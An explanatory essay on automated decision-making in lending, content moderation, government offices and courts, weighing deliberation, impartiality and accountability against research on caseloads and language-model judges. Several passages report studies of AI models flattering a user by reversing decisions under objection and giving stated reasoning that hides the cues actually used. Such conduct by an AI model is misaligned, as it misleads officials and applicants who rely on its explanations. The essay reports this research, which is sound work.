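# Deliberation, impartiality and accountability in automated decision-making

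## What is automated, what is accelerated, and what was expected of the human

Automated decision-making is the use of software to decide something about a person or an item, or to produce a score, flag, draft or recommendation on which someone else bases the decision. Software that does either is an automated decision system. Such a system need not use machine learning. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, also includes systems that use fixed rules and programmed logic. Banks use automated decision systems to assess borrowers, platforms to find prohibited posts, welfare offices to check claims, and some police forces to estimate who will offend again.

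The officials who used to make these decisions unaided were expected to follow three norms. Deliberation means an official weighs the relevant reasons in a case while still open to deciding either way. Impartiality means she decides without personal interest, favouritism or prejudgement, and treats like cases alike. Accountability means she must explain and justify the decision to a body that can question it and impose consequences. Officials have often fallen short of all three, so a fair comparison is between software and the officials an office actually has.

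A decision passes through several stages, and software can enter at any of them. Two invented cases show where.

### A loan application

A self-employed gardener asks a bank for 8,000 euros to buy a van. At intake, software can read her bank statements, check that no page is missing and sort her application into a queue, perhaps a quick one for people on a salary and a slower one for everybody else. A statistical model then scores the application by comparing her record with those of past borrowers and estimating the chance that she will fail to repay. The bank sets cut-offs to turn these estimates into recommendations. It might recommend approval below 4 per cent, refusal above 10 and a closer look at anything in between.

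Suppose her estimate is 11 per cent and the loan officer sees "refuse" on his screen. He notices that her low balances all fall in winter, when gardeners earn little, and that she has paid her rent on time for nine years. If the bank's rules let him take that into account, he has discretion, the freedom a rule leaves an official to decide according to the particular case. If he then grants the loan, that is an override, a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. If no recommendation takes effect until he has approved or changed it, he is a human in the loop. An officer can be in the loop without having discretion, for example if the bank makes him confirm every refusal but forbids him to reverse any.

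The score can be wrong in two ways. Because the model predicts default, a false positive is an applicant it marks as a likely defaulter who would have repaid, and a false negative is an applicant it passes who then defaults. The bank discovers its false negatives when the payments stop, but it hardly ever discovers its false positives, because someone who never got the loan has no chance to repay it.

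Software can also draft the letter explaining the decision and afterwards monitor the account for missed payments. Errors in the letter can go unnoticed, though drafting looks like the most harmless of these jobs. If the application failed because of the winter balances but the letter cites a short credit history, the gardener will contest the wrong reason.

Finally, software can decide alone, even when the sum is trivial. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because she had not passed an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the EU Court of Justice's judgment of 27 February 2025 in her case. If the operator's staff simply apply the agency's result, the agency's software has made the decision, even though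 the operator issues the refusal.

Borrowers in the European Union will soon have a firmer right to challenge automated credit assessments. Article 18(8) of Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit gives applicants a right to human intervention when an assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. This includes the right to a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic. Applicants may also give the lender their own view and request a review of both the assessment and the lending decision, according to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*. Member states must apply the directive from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). These rights bring in a person after the assessment, at the borrower's request, so a borrower who does not ask may be assessed without any human involvement.

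### A flagged post

A user uploads a phone video of a street beating, with a caption asking for witnesses. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, flags the video as graphic violence. The platform's software may remove it at once, or rank it against other flagged posts by likely harm and place it in a moderator's queue.

If a moderator does look at flagged media, she may have only seconds to judge it, as the EDPS describes. Whether that is enough depends on the question. In the EDPS's example, confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law. Similarly, a few seconds are enough to see that the video shows violence, but may well not be enough to read the caption and work out why somebody posted it.

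When harmless posts greatly outnumber violent ones, a classifier can wrongly flag far more posts than it misses. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 posts break the rule on violence, and that the classifier catches 900 of them but also flags 2 per cent of the harmless posts. It misses 100 violent posts (false negatives) and flags 1,980 harmless ones (false positives). More than two thirds of the 2,880 posts in the moderators' queue are therefore harmless, although the classifier was right about 98 per cent of harmless posts. The platform can require stronger evidence before the system flags a post, which protects innocent users but lets more violence through. Whoever sets that threshold decides which mistake is worse before the moderators review any posts.

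Once the video is down, the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the platform to send the user a "statement of reasons" that cites the law or the term of service behind the removal. The European Commission collects these statements in a public database. The user can then appeal to the platform. Platforms have reversed almost 50 million of the 165 million decisions that users appealed through internal channels, or 30 per cent, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users choose what to appeal, and presumably choose the decisions they think are wrong, so this is not an error rate for moderation as a whole.

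Platforms also have to monitor what they do and publish reports on it. According to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, these reports cover notices from users and from "trusted flaggers" of illegal material, how long the platform took to act, the outcome of appeals and the use of automated tools.

### Software in public offices

Governments put software into the same places. In November 2025 Canada published a register of AI in its federal government, with over 400 systems from 42 institutions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, went through all 409 entries and grouped them by the support they give:

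- Informational systems retrieve, summarise or draft text.
- Predictive systems estimate a risk or an outcome. The border agency scores low-value courier packages this way, and the employment department uses a model to find unemployment insurance cases in which a recalculation would change nothing.
- Prescriptive systems direct attention or propose a next step, such as the tool that highlights "essential details" for officers who assess requests to hire foreign workers.
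- Operational automation takes over clerical work such as turning scanned permits into data.

Das and colleagues found that 86 per cent of the systems in the register serve internal purposes, and that 39 per cent were in production while 44 per cent were still in development. Their account of how the systems affect officials is plausible, but they inferred it from the register's descriptions and did not observe anyone at work. An official who used to read the file and now checks a summary of it has moved from interpreting to verifying, and Das and colleagues think this narrows the range of readings a case can get. The entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret outputs or recognise failures.

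The American count is much larger. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 and classed 445 of them as "high-impact", according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The total excludes the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies but includes planned and retired projects. Agencies had deployed or piloted only 1,818 of the uses, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Growth is harder to judge. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, but the agency told the news site FedScoop that the cause was a change in reporting.

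The "high-impact" label depends on the difference between recommending and deciding. A use qualifies if the AI is a "principal basis" for a decision or action. Agencies presumed 110 uses to be high-impact and then determined that they were not. The Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter says in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that many of them argued the AI was not a principal basis. She calls the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, objects that it can be very hard to tell whether an output was the principal basis, and much easier to tell whether it played any part in the process.

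The experience of an English police force supports her point. In 2017 Durham Constabulary introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, and the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool. Agreement alone proves little, since a good officer and a good tool should often agree. But nobody could tell from the record of a single case whether the officer had weighed the matter and agreed or had copied the answer. The EDPS would therefore have organisations presume automation wherever staff rely heavily on recommendations, and supervise the system as if it ran alone, which is nearly the opposite of the American test.

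### What gets faster

People use "faster decisions" to describe different changes. The loan officer in the earlier example has seven hours a day and spends 30 minutes on each file, so his throughput, the number of cases he decides in a given time, is 14 a day.

Now suppose the bank buys a summarising tool that cuts his time per file from 30 minutes to 20. If he still gets 14 files, throughput stays the same and he has two hours and twenty minutes left, some of which he could spend on the hard cases. If his manager raises the quota to 21, throughput rises by half and the spare time is gone. Alternatively, the bank could leave his routine alone and let software decide 86 of every 100 applications without him. He would still spend half an hour on each of his 14 files. The bank could truthfully report an average of 4.2 minutes of human attention per application, even though 86 of every 100 applicants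 received none.

In 2024 the British Home Office piloted two AI tools for officials who decide asylum claims. One summarises the transcript of the applicant's interview, which can exceed 50 pages, and the other searches official guidance on the country the applicant came from. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that officials with the summaries got through transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32 per cent. This implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49. The search tool saved 37 minutes a case. Both figures are based on small groups of officials who logged their own times.

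Spot checks found decisions of similar quality with and without the tools. However, specialists read every summary before any official used it, and they withdrew 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete. An office that used the summary tool without that check would save more labour, but the pilot did not test the tool that way. The Home Office also published minutes saved per case but no figure for cases per official, so it is unclear how the saved time was used. The minister Norris (2025), in *Asylum*, told Parliament that the search tool has since gone to all asylum decision-makers.

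The Home Office says that both tools respect the "human in the loop" principle, meaning that officials cannot decide a claim using either tool alone. A legal opinion reported by EIN, a British immigration law information service, makes a different complaint, that the tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" and do more than index the sources. The official still decides the claim, but relies partly on text that neither the applicant nor any country expert wrote.

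Robodebt, the scheme by which Australia recovered supposed welfare overpayments between 2016 and 2019, is the clearest case of automation increasing the number of decisions per reviewer. Software compared tax records with the income that claimants had reported, and a mismatch often led to a debt notice. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, their performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many of them processed notices without proper review.

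From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm in Poland's employment service sorted jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy caseloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Human decision-making can therefore end because of workloads and managers' instructions, without a specific end date or any change to the official procedure.

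### Keeping one norm and losing another

The three norms make different demands, and a system can meet one while failing another. The gardener's score came from the same formula as everyone else's. Friendship and mood don't affect the formula, so two applicants with identical inputs get identical scores, which is part of impartiality. But if the gardener's nine years of punctual rent are not among the inputs, deliberation is missing unless the officer weighs them. An officer who thinks hard about the gardener's winters because his own brother is a gardener has deliberated, but not impartially.

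Accountability can survive without deliberation or impartiality. A platform that removes a street video without human review, sends a correct statement of reasons, hears the appeal and restores the video has answered for a decision that nobody deliberated on. A careful and fair official who keeps no record of her reasons gives an appeal body very little to examine. Software is often better at keeping records, but accountability involves more than records. In *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop*, Albiston, Breaux and colleagues (2026) trace it from prevention and detection through evidence to judgment and punishment, and insist on asking to whom a system is accountable and for what. Even a perfect log does not settle either question if no outside body may open it.

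A system can also fail on all three counts while applying one rule to everybody. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise students' grades based on their school's past results. A strong student could lose a grade because earlier pupils at the same school had done badly. About 40 per cent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students were hit hardest. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

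## Deliberation: what it is, and whether a rule or a machine can do it

Deliberation consists of attending to the relevant reasons, attending to the particular case, and being open to deciding either way. The loan officer who noticed the gardener's winter balances and punctual rent attended to her case, but he deliberated only if those facts could have changed his mind. If he had settled on refusal before he opened the file, he read it carefully but did not deliberate.

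In the traditional picture described by Dhami and Belton (2017) in *On getting inside the judge's mind*, a judge takes in all the available information, weighs each item by its significance and integrates the whole into a decision. Deliberation also requires openness, which comes from the legal right to a hearing. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, argue that someone who has already decided cannot give a fair hearing, because hearing a party includes the possibility of being persuaded by them. They also argue that a judge can be too easily persuaded, since one who agrees with whichever advocate spoke last, or spoke best, has let the advocates decide the case.

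English administrative law protects openness through the rule against fettering discretion. An official given discretion by statute may adopt a policy, but she may not refuse to consider exceptions to it. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a ministry paid grants towards industrial equipment but excluded any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had bought many gas cylinders at about £20 each. The company lost because the House of Lords held that a ministry may apply even a precise rule, so long as it will listen to anyone with something new to say. On that reasoning, a welfare office could use a score as its normal guide but could not tell staff to ignore whatever a claimant says against the score.

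### Time, accuracy and written reasons

The time spent on a decision is an unreliable measure of deliberation, though it is the one people usually use. A judge can spend an hour on a file looking for support for a conclusion she reached in the first minute, and an experienced clerk can settle an easy case properly in two minutes. Deliberation does need some time, however, and heavy caseloads do harm by leaving too little for it.

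A program can be accurate without deliberating. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two fictional cases of rape and violence with those of 123 retired judges. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average, which the researchers used as a stand-in for the unknown correct sentence. But a program that printed the judges' average for each case would get a perfect score on this measure. In *AI and the Law*, Katz proposes evaluating legal AI on accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness. Sensitivity comes closest to deliberation, if it means that the answer changes when a relevant fact changes.

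Written reasons can mislead too. An official may report what persuaded her, or she may decide first and then write reasons that will survive an appeal. To judge whether she deliberated, it is better to ask what would have changed her decision than how long she took, whether she was right or what she wrote.

### Three hard cases

A benefits officer might read 200 files in a month and agree with the software's score every time. As with the Durham officers and their risk tool, we cannot tell from her record whether she weighed the cases or copied the scores. Her manager could find out by slipping in a few files where the score is plainly wrong, for example because the software counted a salary twice. If she confirms those scores too, she was not deliberating on the other files.

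A simple rule can beat a careful judge. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) quotes a survey by Hastie and Dawes, who found expert judgements "virtually never better than a mechanical judgment rule". *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reports that Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict judges' own release decisions in bail cases. In a simulation where the model replaced the judges, it reduced crime more than they did. The model probably did better because it copied how the judges usually weighed cases and left out influences that varied between hearings, such as tiredness or a vivid but irrelevant detail.

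The model did not deliberate, since nothing outside its inputs could change its output, and it still did better. That is a strong reason to use such a rule when a decision depends on a prediction that someone can later check, but a weaker one when the question is what someone deserves, because no later event shows that a criminal sentence was correct.

A language model that writes out its reasons before answering is harder to classify. It can take in the gardener's whole file, including the rent and the winters, and produce a paragraph that appears to weigh them. It seems to take better account of her case than any credit score does. Whether it deliberates depends on whether relevant facts and arguments change its answer while irrelevant ones do not, and on whether the reasons it writes are connected to how it reaches that answer. Researchers have begun to test both.

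### The argument that automation removes deliberation

Critics of automated decisions often rely on an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Deliberating on a case means responding to whatever reasons are relevant in it, including reasons that nobody foresaw.
2. An automated decision system responds only to the inputs its designers chose, and combines them in a way they fixed beforehand.
3. So when a case contains a relevant reason that the designers left out, the system cannot respond to it.
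4. If the software decides alone, or the official merely confirms its output, no person responds to that reason either.
5. Therefore nobody deliberates on the case.

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, who defended the use of machine learning by American agencies in *Regulating by Robot* (2017), reply that people still have to choose what the system should aim at, which data it uses and how it trades one kind of error against another. On this view, deliberation has moved from the official at the counter to the people who write the rule. Coan and Surden similarly argue in *Lawfare* that language models' impressive abilities do not remove the need for human judgement.

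There is evidence that such choices matter a great deal. Pruss and Allen argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that using a language model to find the ordinary meaning of a word in a statute takes discretionary decisions, although some judges hope the method is objective. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, collected 158,388 decisions from five systems on whether a party should break a contract when doing so is profitable. On identical cases, the models' rates of recommending a breach differed by as much as 96 percentage points. Rizner concludes that choosing a model is now an exercise of legal judgement. This only partly helps Coglianese and Lehr, because a firm that picked its model for the price made that legal choice with hardly any deliberation.

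Reuben Binns gives a different answer in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), based on what he calls individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits. However carefully the bank's designers thought, they considered classes of borrowers and not the gardener herself. If something unusual about her case ought to count, good design will not help her unless someone can look at the case.

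Two officials who each judge cases on their merits may treat like cases differently. Some decisions also do not call for individual assessment. Few people want an official to assess each 17-year-old's maturity before an election, and a fixed voting age also stops officials from favouring their friends. The dispute is therefore about whether unusual facts should count in a given decision. Where they should, the *British Oxygen* ruling suggests a workable division in which officials deliberate once about the policy and someone stays available to hear why it should not apply.

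### How much officials deliberate without software

The argument also holds only if there was deliberation to remove, and research on bail gives reasons to doubt that there was. Dhami and Ayton (2001) asked magistrates whether they would grant bail in a set of realistic cases, then compared how well two kinds of model fit their decisions. A weighing model adds up all the factors, so strong ties to the community can make up for a bad record. The "matching heuristic" checks one factor at a time and stops at the first that points towards refusal, so later factors can't make up for it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a heuristic with only two factors gave the best fit for 75.5 per cent of the magistrates.

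Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, then studied real decisions in two courts, and again a simple heuristic predicted them better than a model based on due process. She describes the magistrates as "passing the buck" because they relied on what the police, the prosecution and the previous bench had decided. Those earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case. Relying on them is more troubling than using few factors. Two well-chosen facts about the defendant might be enough for a routine decision, but here the magistrates seem to have followed other officials, whose reasons were unclear.

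Critics objected that Dhami and Ayton had given the heuristic one more adjustable setting than its rivals, which makes a good fit easier. Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, tried to correct for this with 639 files from two Israeli traffic judges, who had a few minutes for a case with some twenty features. The study did not reproduce Dhami's result, but the heuristic fitted nearly as well as the weighing models while using only a fraction of the variables. A few facts probably account for most routine decisions, but it is much less clear how judges combine them.

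The same thing happens in higher courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite Beebe's work on American trademark disputes. Federal courts claim to apply tests of up to thirteen factors to judge whether consumers would confuse two brands, but two factors, the similarity of the marks and the closeness of the products, appear to decide the matter.

None of these studies observed what a judge was thinking. A magistrate might consider every fact and find that only two usually matter, and a two-factor model would still predict her decisions well. The rare cases in which a third fact should have changed the result would better show whether she considered it, but an overall measure of fit gives little information about those cases.

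It is harder to argue that recruiters deliberate. Lerner and Bergman (2024), whom Li and colleagues cite, found that recruiters for software engineering roles spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. In that time a recruiter can see that an applicant lacks a required qualification, but can hardly work out why someone changed careers at forty.

In offices like these, automation may remove little regular deliberation, but it can remove the chance of it. A magistrate who usually relies on the police can still respond when a defence lawyer points to an unusual fact, while a program that uses only two factors cannot.

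### Language models as judges

A language model can use more than two factors, so it needs separate tests. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. Participants decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, in which the experimenters varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, which was also true of law students. The opposite was true of the federal judges. Posner and Saran tried various prompts but could not make the model behave more like the judges.

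In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described a later experiment on choice of law, the question of which jurisdiction's rules govern a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and without error. Whether this difference counts for or against the models depends on the case. If sympathy had no proper place in the war crimes appeal, GPT-4o responded to the right reason and the judges to the wrong one.

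*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) avoids this difficulty by changing the instructions. Its six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide justly, whereas people balanced the two. This is better evidence of a failure to deliberate than the war crimes case, because weighing means letting competing reasons count at the same time. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them only somewhat less rigid.

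Other tests have had mixed results. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) put 25 questions about what is legally "reasonable" to 26 models and to human participants. The models' answers were generally similar to the human ones, but they varied less, leaned towards governments and corporations, and occasionally turned a flexible standard into a fixed rule. Models can also be influenced by who is involved. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), prestige swayed the models less than it sways people, but the models showed a stronger "virtuous victim effect", the tendency to think better of someone's character because somebody wronged them.

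Suttle and Lillis tested openness itself. They took 15 real appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which at least one judge had dissented, so that competent lawyers plainly could disagree. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments, and 20 model set-ups acted as judges. Each advocate appeared at random on either side. A judge whom arguments never moved would therefore let each advocate win half the time. For any two advocates, Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as

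|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the number of wins for each advocate and n is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, the result is 50/200, or 0.25. The average across all pairs of advocates ran from 0.08 to 0.20, depending on the judge, which means that the stronger advocate won roughly 58 to 70 per cent of the time. When the strongest faced the weakest, it won between 63 and over 90 per cent.

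A low score can mean that a judge holds a considered view, or that it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. To distinguish these explanations, Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two sides. They also had each model decide a case without arguments and then gave it an argument for the opposite result, sometimes together with its own earlier decision. The table shows how often the outcome changed for five of the set-ups.

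| Judge model | Order of the sides swapped | Opposing argument only | Opposing argument plus the model's own earlier decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no thinking | 23% | 29% | 88% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 82% | 77% |

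GPT-5 nano's verdict often depended on which side came first, although it had the lowest average persuadability of all the models and would look like the firmest judge on that measure alone. The two Claude models changed their answers far more often when they saw their own decision followed by a user's objection. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a habit of agreeing with the user that training for helpfulness can produce. In court, a model hears two sides and has no single user to agree with, but it does have one when an official argues with it about a case.

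Some of the switching was random. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro departed from its usual answer in 8 per cent of runs, compared with 11 per cent when the order changed. Humans also have no firm standard for how far an argument should move a judge. When two law graduates each picked the more persuasive argument in 180 pairs, they agreed on only 100.

### Whether the written reasons produced the answer

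A model's prose is weak evidence of how it reached a decision. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. GPT-4.1's answers looked like authentic judgments at first glance, but the examiners found them imprecise even on formulaic questions of statutory interpretation.

Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. They usually test this by adding a cue that should not affect the decision and checking whether the model's explanation mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then often chose A on a new question where it was wrong, and justified the choice using the question's content without mentioning the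 pattern. Yanda Chen and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), put hints in questions and found that models trained to reason at length usually did not mention the hints they had used.

There is less evidence from legal tasks, but it suggests the same conclusion. Suttle and Lillis noticed that a model occasionally seemed to name a winning party that contradicted the reasoning it had just given, though they did not count how often. Katz and Zamir found that requiring reasons had little effect on the models' decisions, in contrast to its effect on people's. The models' answers may not have depended on the written reasons, or the reasons may only have supported answers the models would have reached anyway.

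Posner says of AI judges that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". He thinks human judges also have an "official story" that differs from how they decide. The problem becomes more serious when a judge adopts a model's reasons, because she may then sign an explanation that reflects neither how she decided nor how the model produced its output. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, commented on a trial judge who had told a newspaper that he used AI in an election case. The court quoted a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026).

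An office that wants to know whether a model responds to the case can test its answers. It can submit the same file twice, swapping the order of the two sides the second time, and then a third time with one relevant fact changed, such as the nine years of punctual rent. Swapping the order should not change the answer. If changing the rent history never changes the answer either, even in close cases, then a paragraph about the rent in the model's output is not evidence that the model weighed it.

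## Speed and volume: what happens to review when cases arrive faster

Submitting a file three times to see whether a model responds to it takes staff time, and so does any other careful check. Let V be the number of cases that need review in a day, L the minutes a reviewer needs to review one properly, and C the minutes that all the reviewers have between them. They can review every case properly only if

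V × L ≤ C

Naito (2026) uses this condition in *Flow-by-Flow* to ask how long human review can keep up with AI-generated submissions, and calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. The uncertainty is in L rather than in the multiplication, because what counts as a proper review depends on the case and few offices have measured how many minutes their decisions need.

### A day with 10,000 cases

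Suppose an office has 20 reviewers who each have 360 minutes a day to review cases, for a total of 7,200 minutes. If a proper review takes five minutes, they can handle 1,440 cases a day. The office then buys software that drafts decisions, and 10,000 drafts arrive each day. If the reviewers look at every draft, they can spend about 43 seconds on each.

In this example, which uses invented rates, 5 per cent of drafts are wrong, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors when they have five minutes per draft but only 30 per cent when they have 43 seconds.

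| | 1,440 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 5 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Wrong drafts | 72 | 500 |
| Errors caught | 58 | 150 |
| Errors missed | 14 | 350 |

There are seven times as many cases and 24 times as many missed errors, but a manager who counts corrections would see them rise from 58 to 150 and might think that review had improved. In Naito's general version, V is the number of cases, p is the share of drafts that are wrong, and d is the share of errors that reviewers detect. The office misses Vp(1 − d) errors and sees only the other Vpd.

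The reviewers could instead give 1,440 of the 10,000 drafts the full five minutes and let the rest through. If they chose at random, they would catch 58 errors and miss 442, which is worse than glancing at everything. To do as well as glancing, they would have to choose drafts of which at least 13 per cent were wrong, so their sense of which drafts look suspicious matters a lot.

Hiring more reviewers raises review capacity, C, but Naito argues that this only delays overload where anyone can submit, as in patent offices, courts and academic journals. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. If the workload grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. This assumes that growth continues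 at the same rate, and one month's surge isn't enough to show that it will. The argument also doesn't apply to a hospital that uses AI on its own patients, because the hospital controls its caseload.

### Why a congested office checks less

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that receives AI drafts and chooses how closely to check each one. A reviewer glances at a draft, notices a vague citation or a missing calculation, and estimates the probability that it contains an error. Checking lowers that probability, but while she checks, every other case waits. She should check a draft only if her estimate is above

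π* = θ / (κK)

where θ is the cost that an hour of her time imposes on the rest of the queue, K is the loss if an error escapes, and κ measures how effective her checking is. When the queue is congested, θ is higher and she lets more drafts through unchecked.

Bartolucci and Vivo compare two situations in which the same number of cases arrive. In the first, most drafts look moderately risky, and the threshold is about 11 per cent. In the second, risky drafts are more common. They take longer to check and more of them come back for correction, so the queue lengthens and the threshold rises to 33 per cent. By their formula, a draft with a 20 per cent chance of error gets about 19 minutes of checking in the first situation and none in the second. A draft with a 50 per cent chance gets 46 minutes in the first and 13 in the second. The reviewer also stops checking once the remaining risk falls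 to the threshold, so in the second situation even the drafts she checks still have a one in three chance of error when she finishes.

This reviewer minimizes the total harm from errors and delay, so she is neither lazy nor biased. But the result depends on what the office includes in K. If it leaves out the applicant's losses and so sets K at half its true value, the threshold doubles for the same θ. Bartolucci and Vivo assume the parameters of this theoretical model and do not test it on real reviewers.

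They also use it to show how faster work can lengthen a queue. The average wait before anyone starts on a case is

W = λq / 2C(C − λm)

where λ is the number of cases arriving per hour, C is now the hours of work the team can do per hour, m is the average time a case takes, and q is the average of the squared times. Squaring gives the occasional very long case extra weight. In their example, a case done by hand takes about an hour. With AI, a reviewer spends half an hour on the draft, but 15 per cent of drafts contain an error she misses and later take more than two hours to put right. The average still falls, from 60 minutes to 51.

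If one case arrives every two hours, the average wait rises from 33 minutes to 42. If nine arrive every ten hours, the wait falls from about five hours to about three, because the team was close to overload and even a small time saving shortens the wait a great deal. A team with 100 hours and 110 cases a week is already overloaded, and would have to put about 61 per cent of the cases through the AI to stop the queue growing. With 120 cases a week, it would stay overloaded even if it used the AI for all of them.

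### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The best evidence that time changes decisions comes from the US Patent Office, which gives examiners fewer hours per application each time they move up a pay grade. A junior examiner (grade GS-7) has 45.1 hours for an application in artificial intelligence, and a senior one (GS-14) has 23.4. For compound tools, a simpler field, the figures are 19.7 and 10.2. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) followed individual examiners through these promotions, using 1.4 million applications.

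As patent examiners' hours per application fell by about half, their grant rates rose by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points. They searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because they require piecing together several earlier sources. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had a junior examiner's hours, the office's overall grant rate would fall by roughly 14 percentage points.

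Promoted examiners have more experience as well as fewer hours per application, but promotions don't come at fixed intervals, so Frakes and Wasserman could separate the two effects. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so senior examiners weren't simply getting better inventions. The last two promotions also reduce supervision, but the earlier ones cut hours without changing supervision.

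It is harder to show that the extra patents were mistakes. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. They support this indirectly by showing that as examination time fell, owners renewed the resulting patents less often and later patents cited them less. The peer-reviewed version of their paper appeared in *The Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2017.

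Examiners with less time granted more patents because patent law presumes that an application qualifies, so an examiner who cannot state a reason for rejecting it must grant the patent. In an office where refusing is easier than granting, a shortage of time should lead to more refusals.

### Checking an answer that already exists

Unlike a patent examiner, who does her own search, someone who reviews AI output starts with an answer in front of her. In experiments on such decisions, Charvi Rastogi and colleagues found that people given more time were less inclined to stay close to the AI's prediction (*Deciding Fast and Slow*, 2022). Using logic puzzles, Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues found that time pressure changed which kinds of AI assistance were most useful, and that people who tended to over-rely on the AI used the assistance differently from those who didn't (*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs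 in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, 2024). The puzzle results may not fully carry over to official decisions, where an applicant's file might contain something unusual.

People can also hurry without a deadline. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants worked on a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) restates the results. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5 per cent of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6 per cent of the time, and those who also got an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60 per cent of the time. GPT-4 is now an old model and newer ones would fail on different problems, but finishing sooner did not show the consultants that GPT-4 was a poor choice for this one.

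Lijo then tested what happens when a reviewer is misinformed about how often drafts are wrong. The reviewers were AI models, so the experiment is not direct evidence about people. One Claude model drafted financial briefs of nine figures, and another checked them with a tool for looking up the true figures. Lijo planted a wrong figure in 30 per cent of the drafts. When he told the reviewer the true rate, it looked up figures in all 40 reviews and no wrong figure got through. When he told it the rate was 3 per cent, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 per cent of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure.

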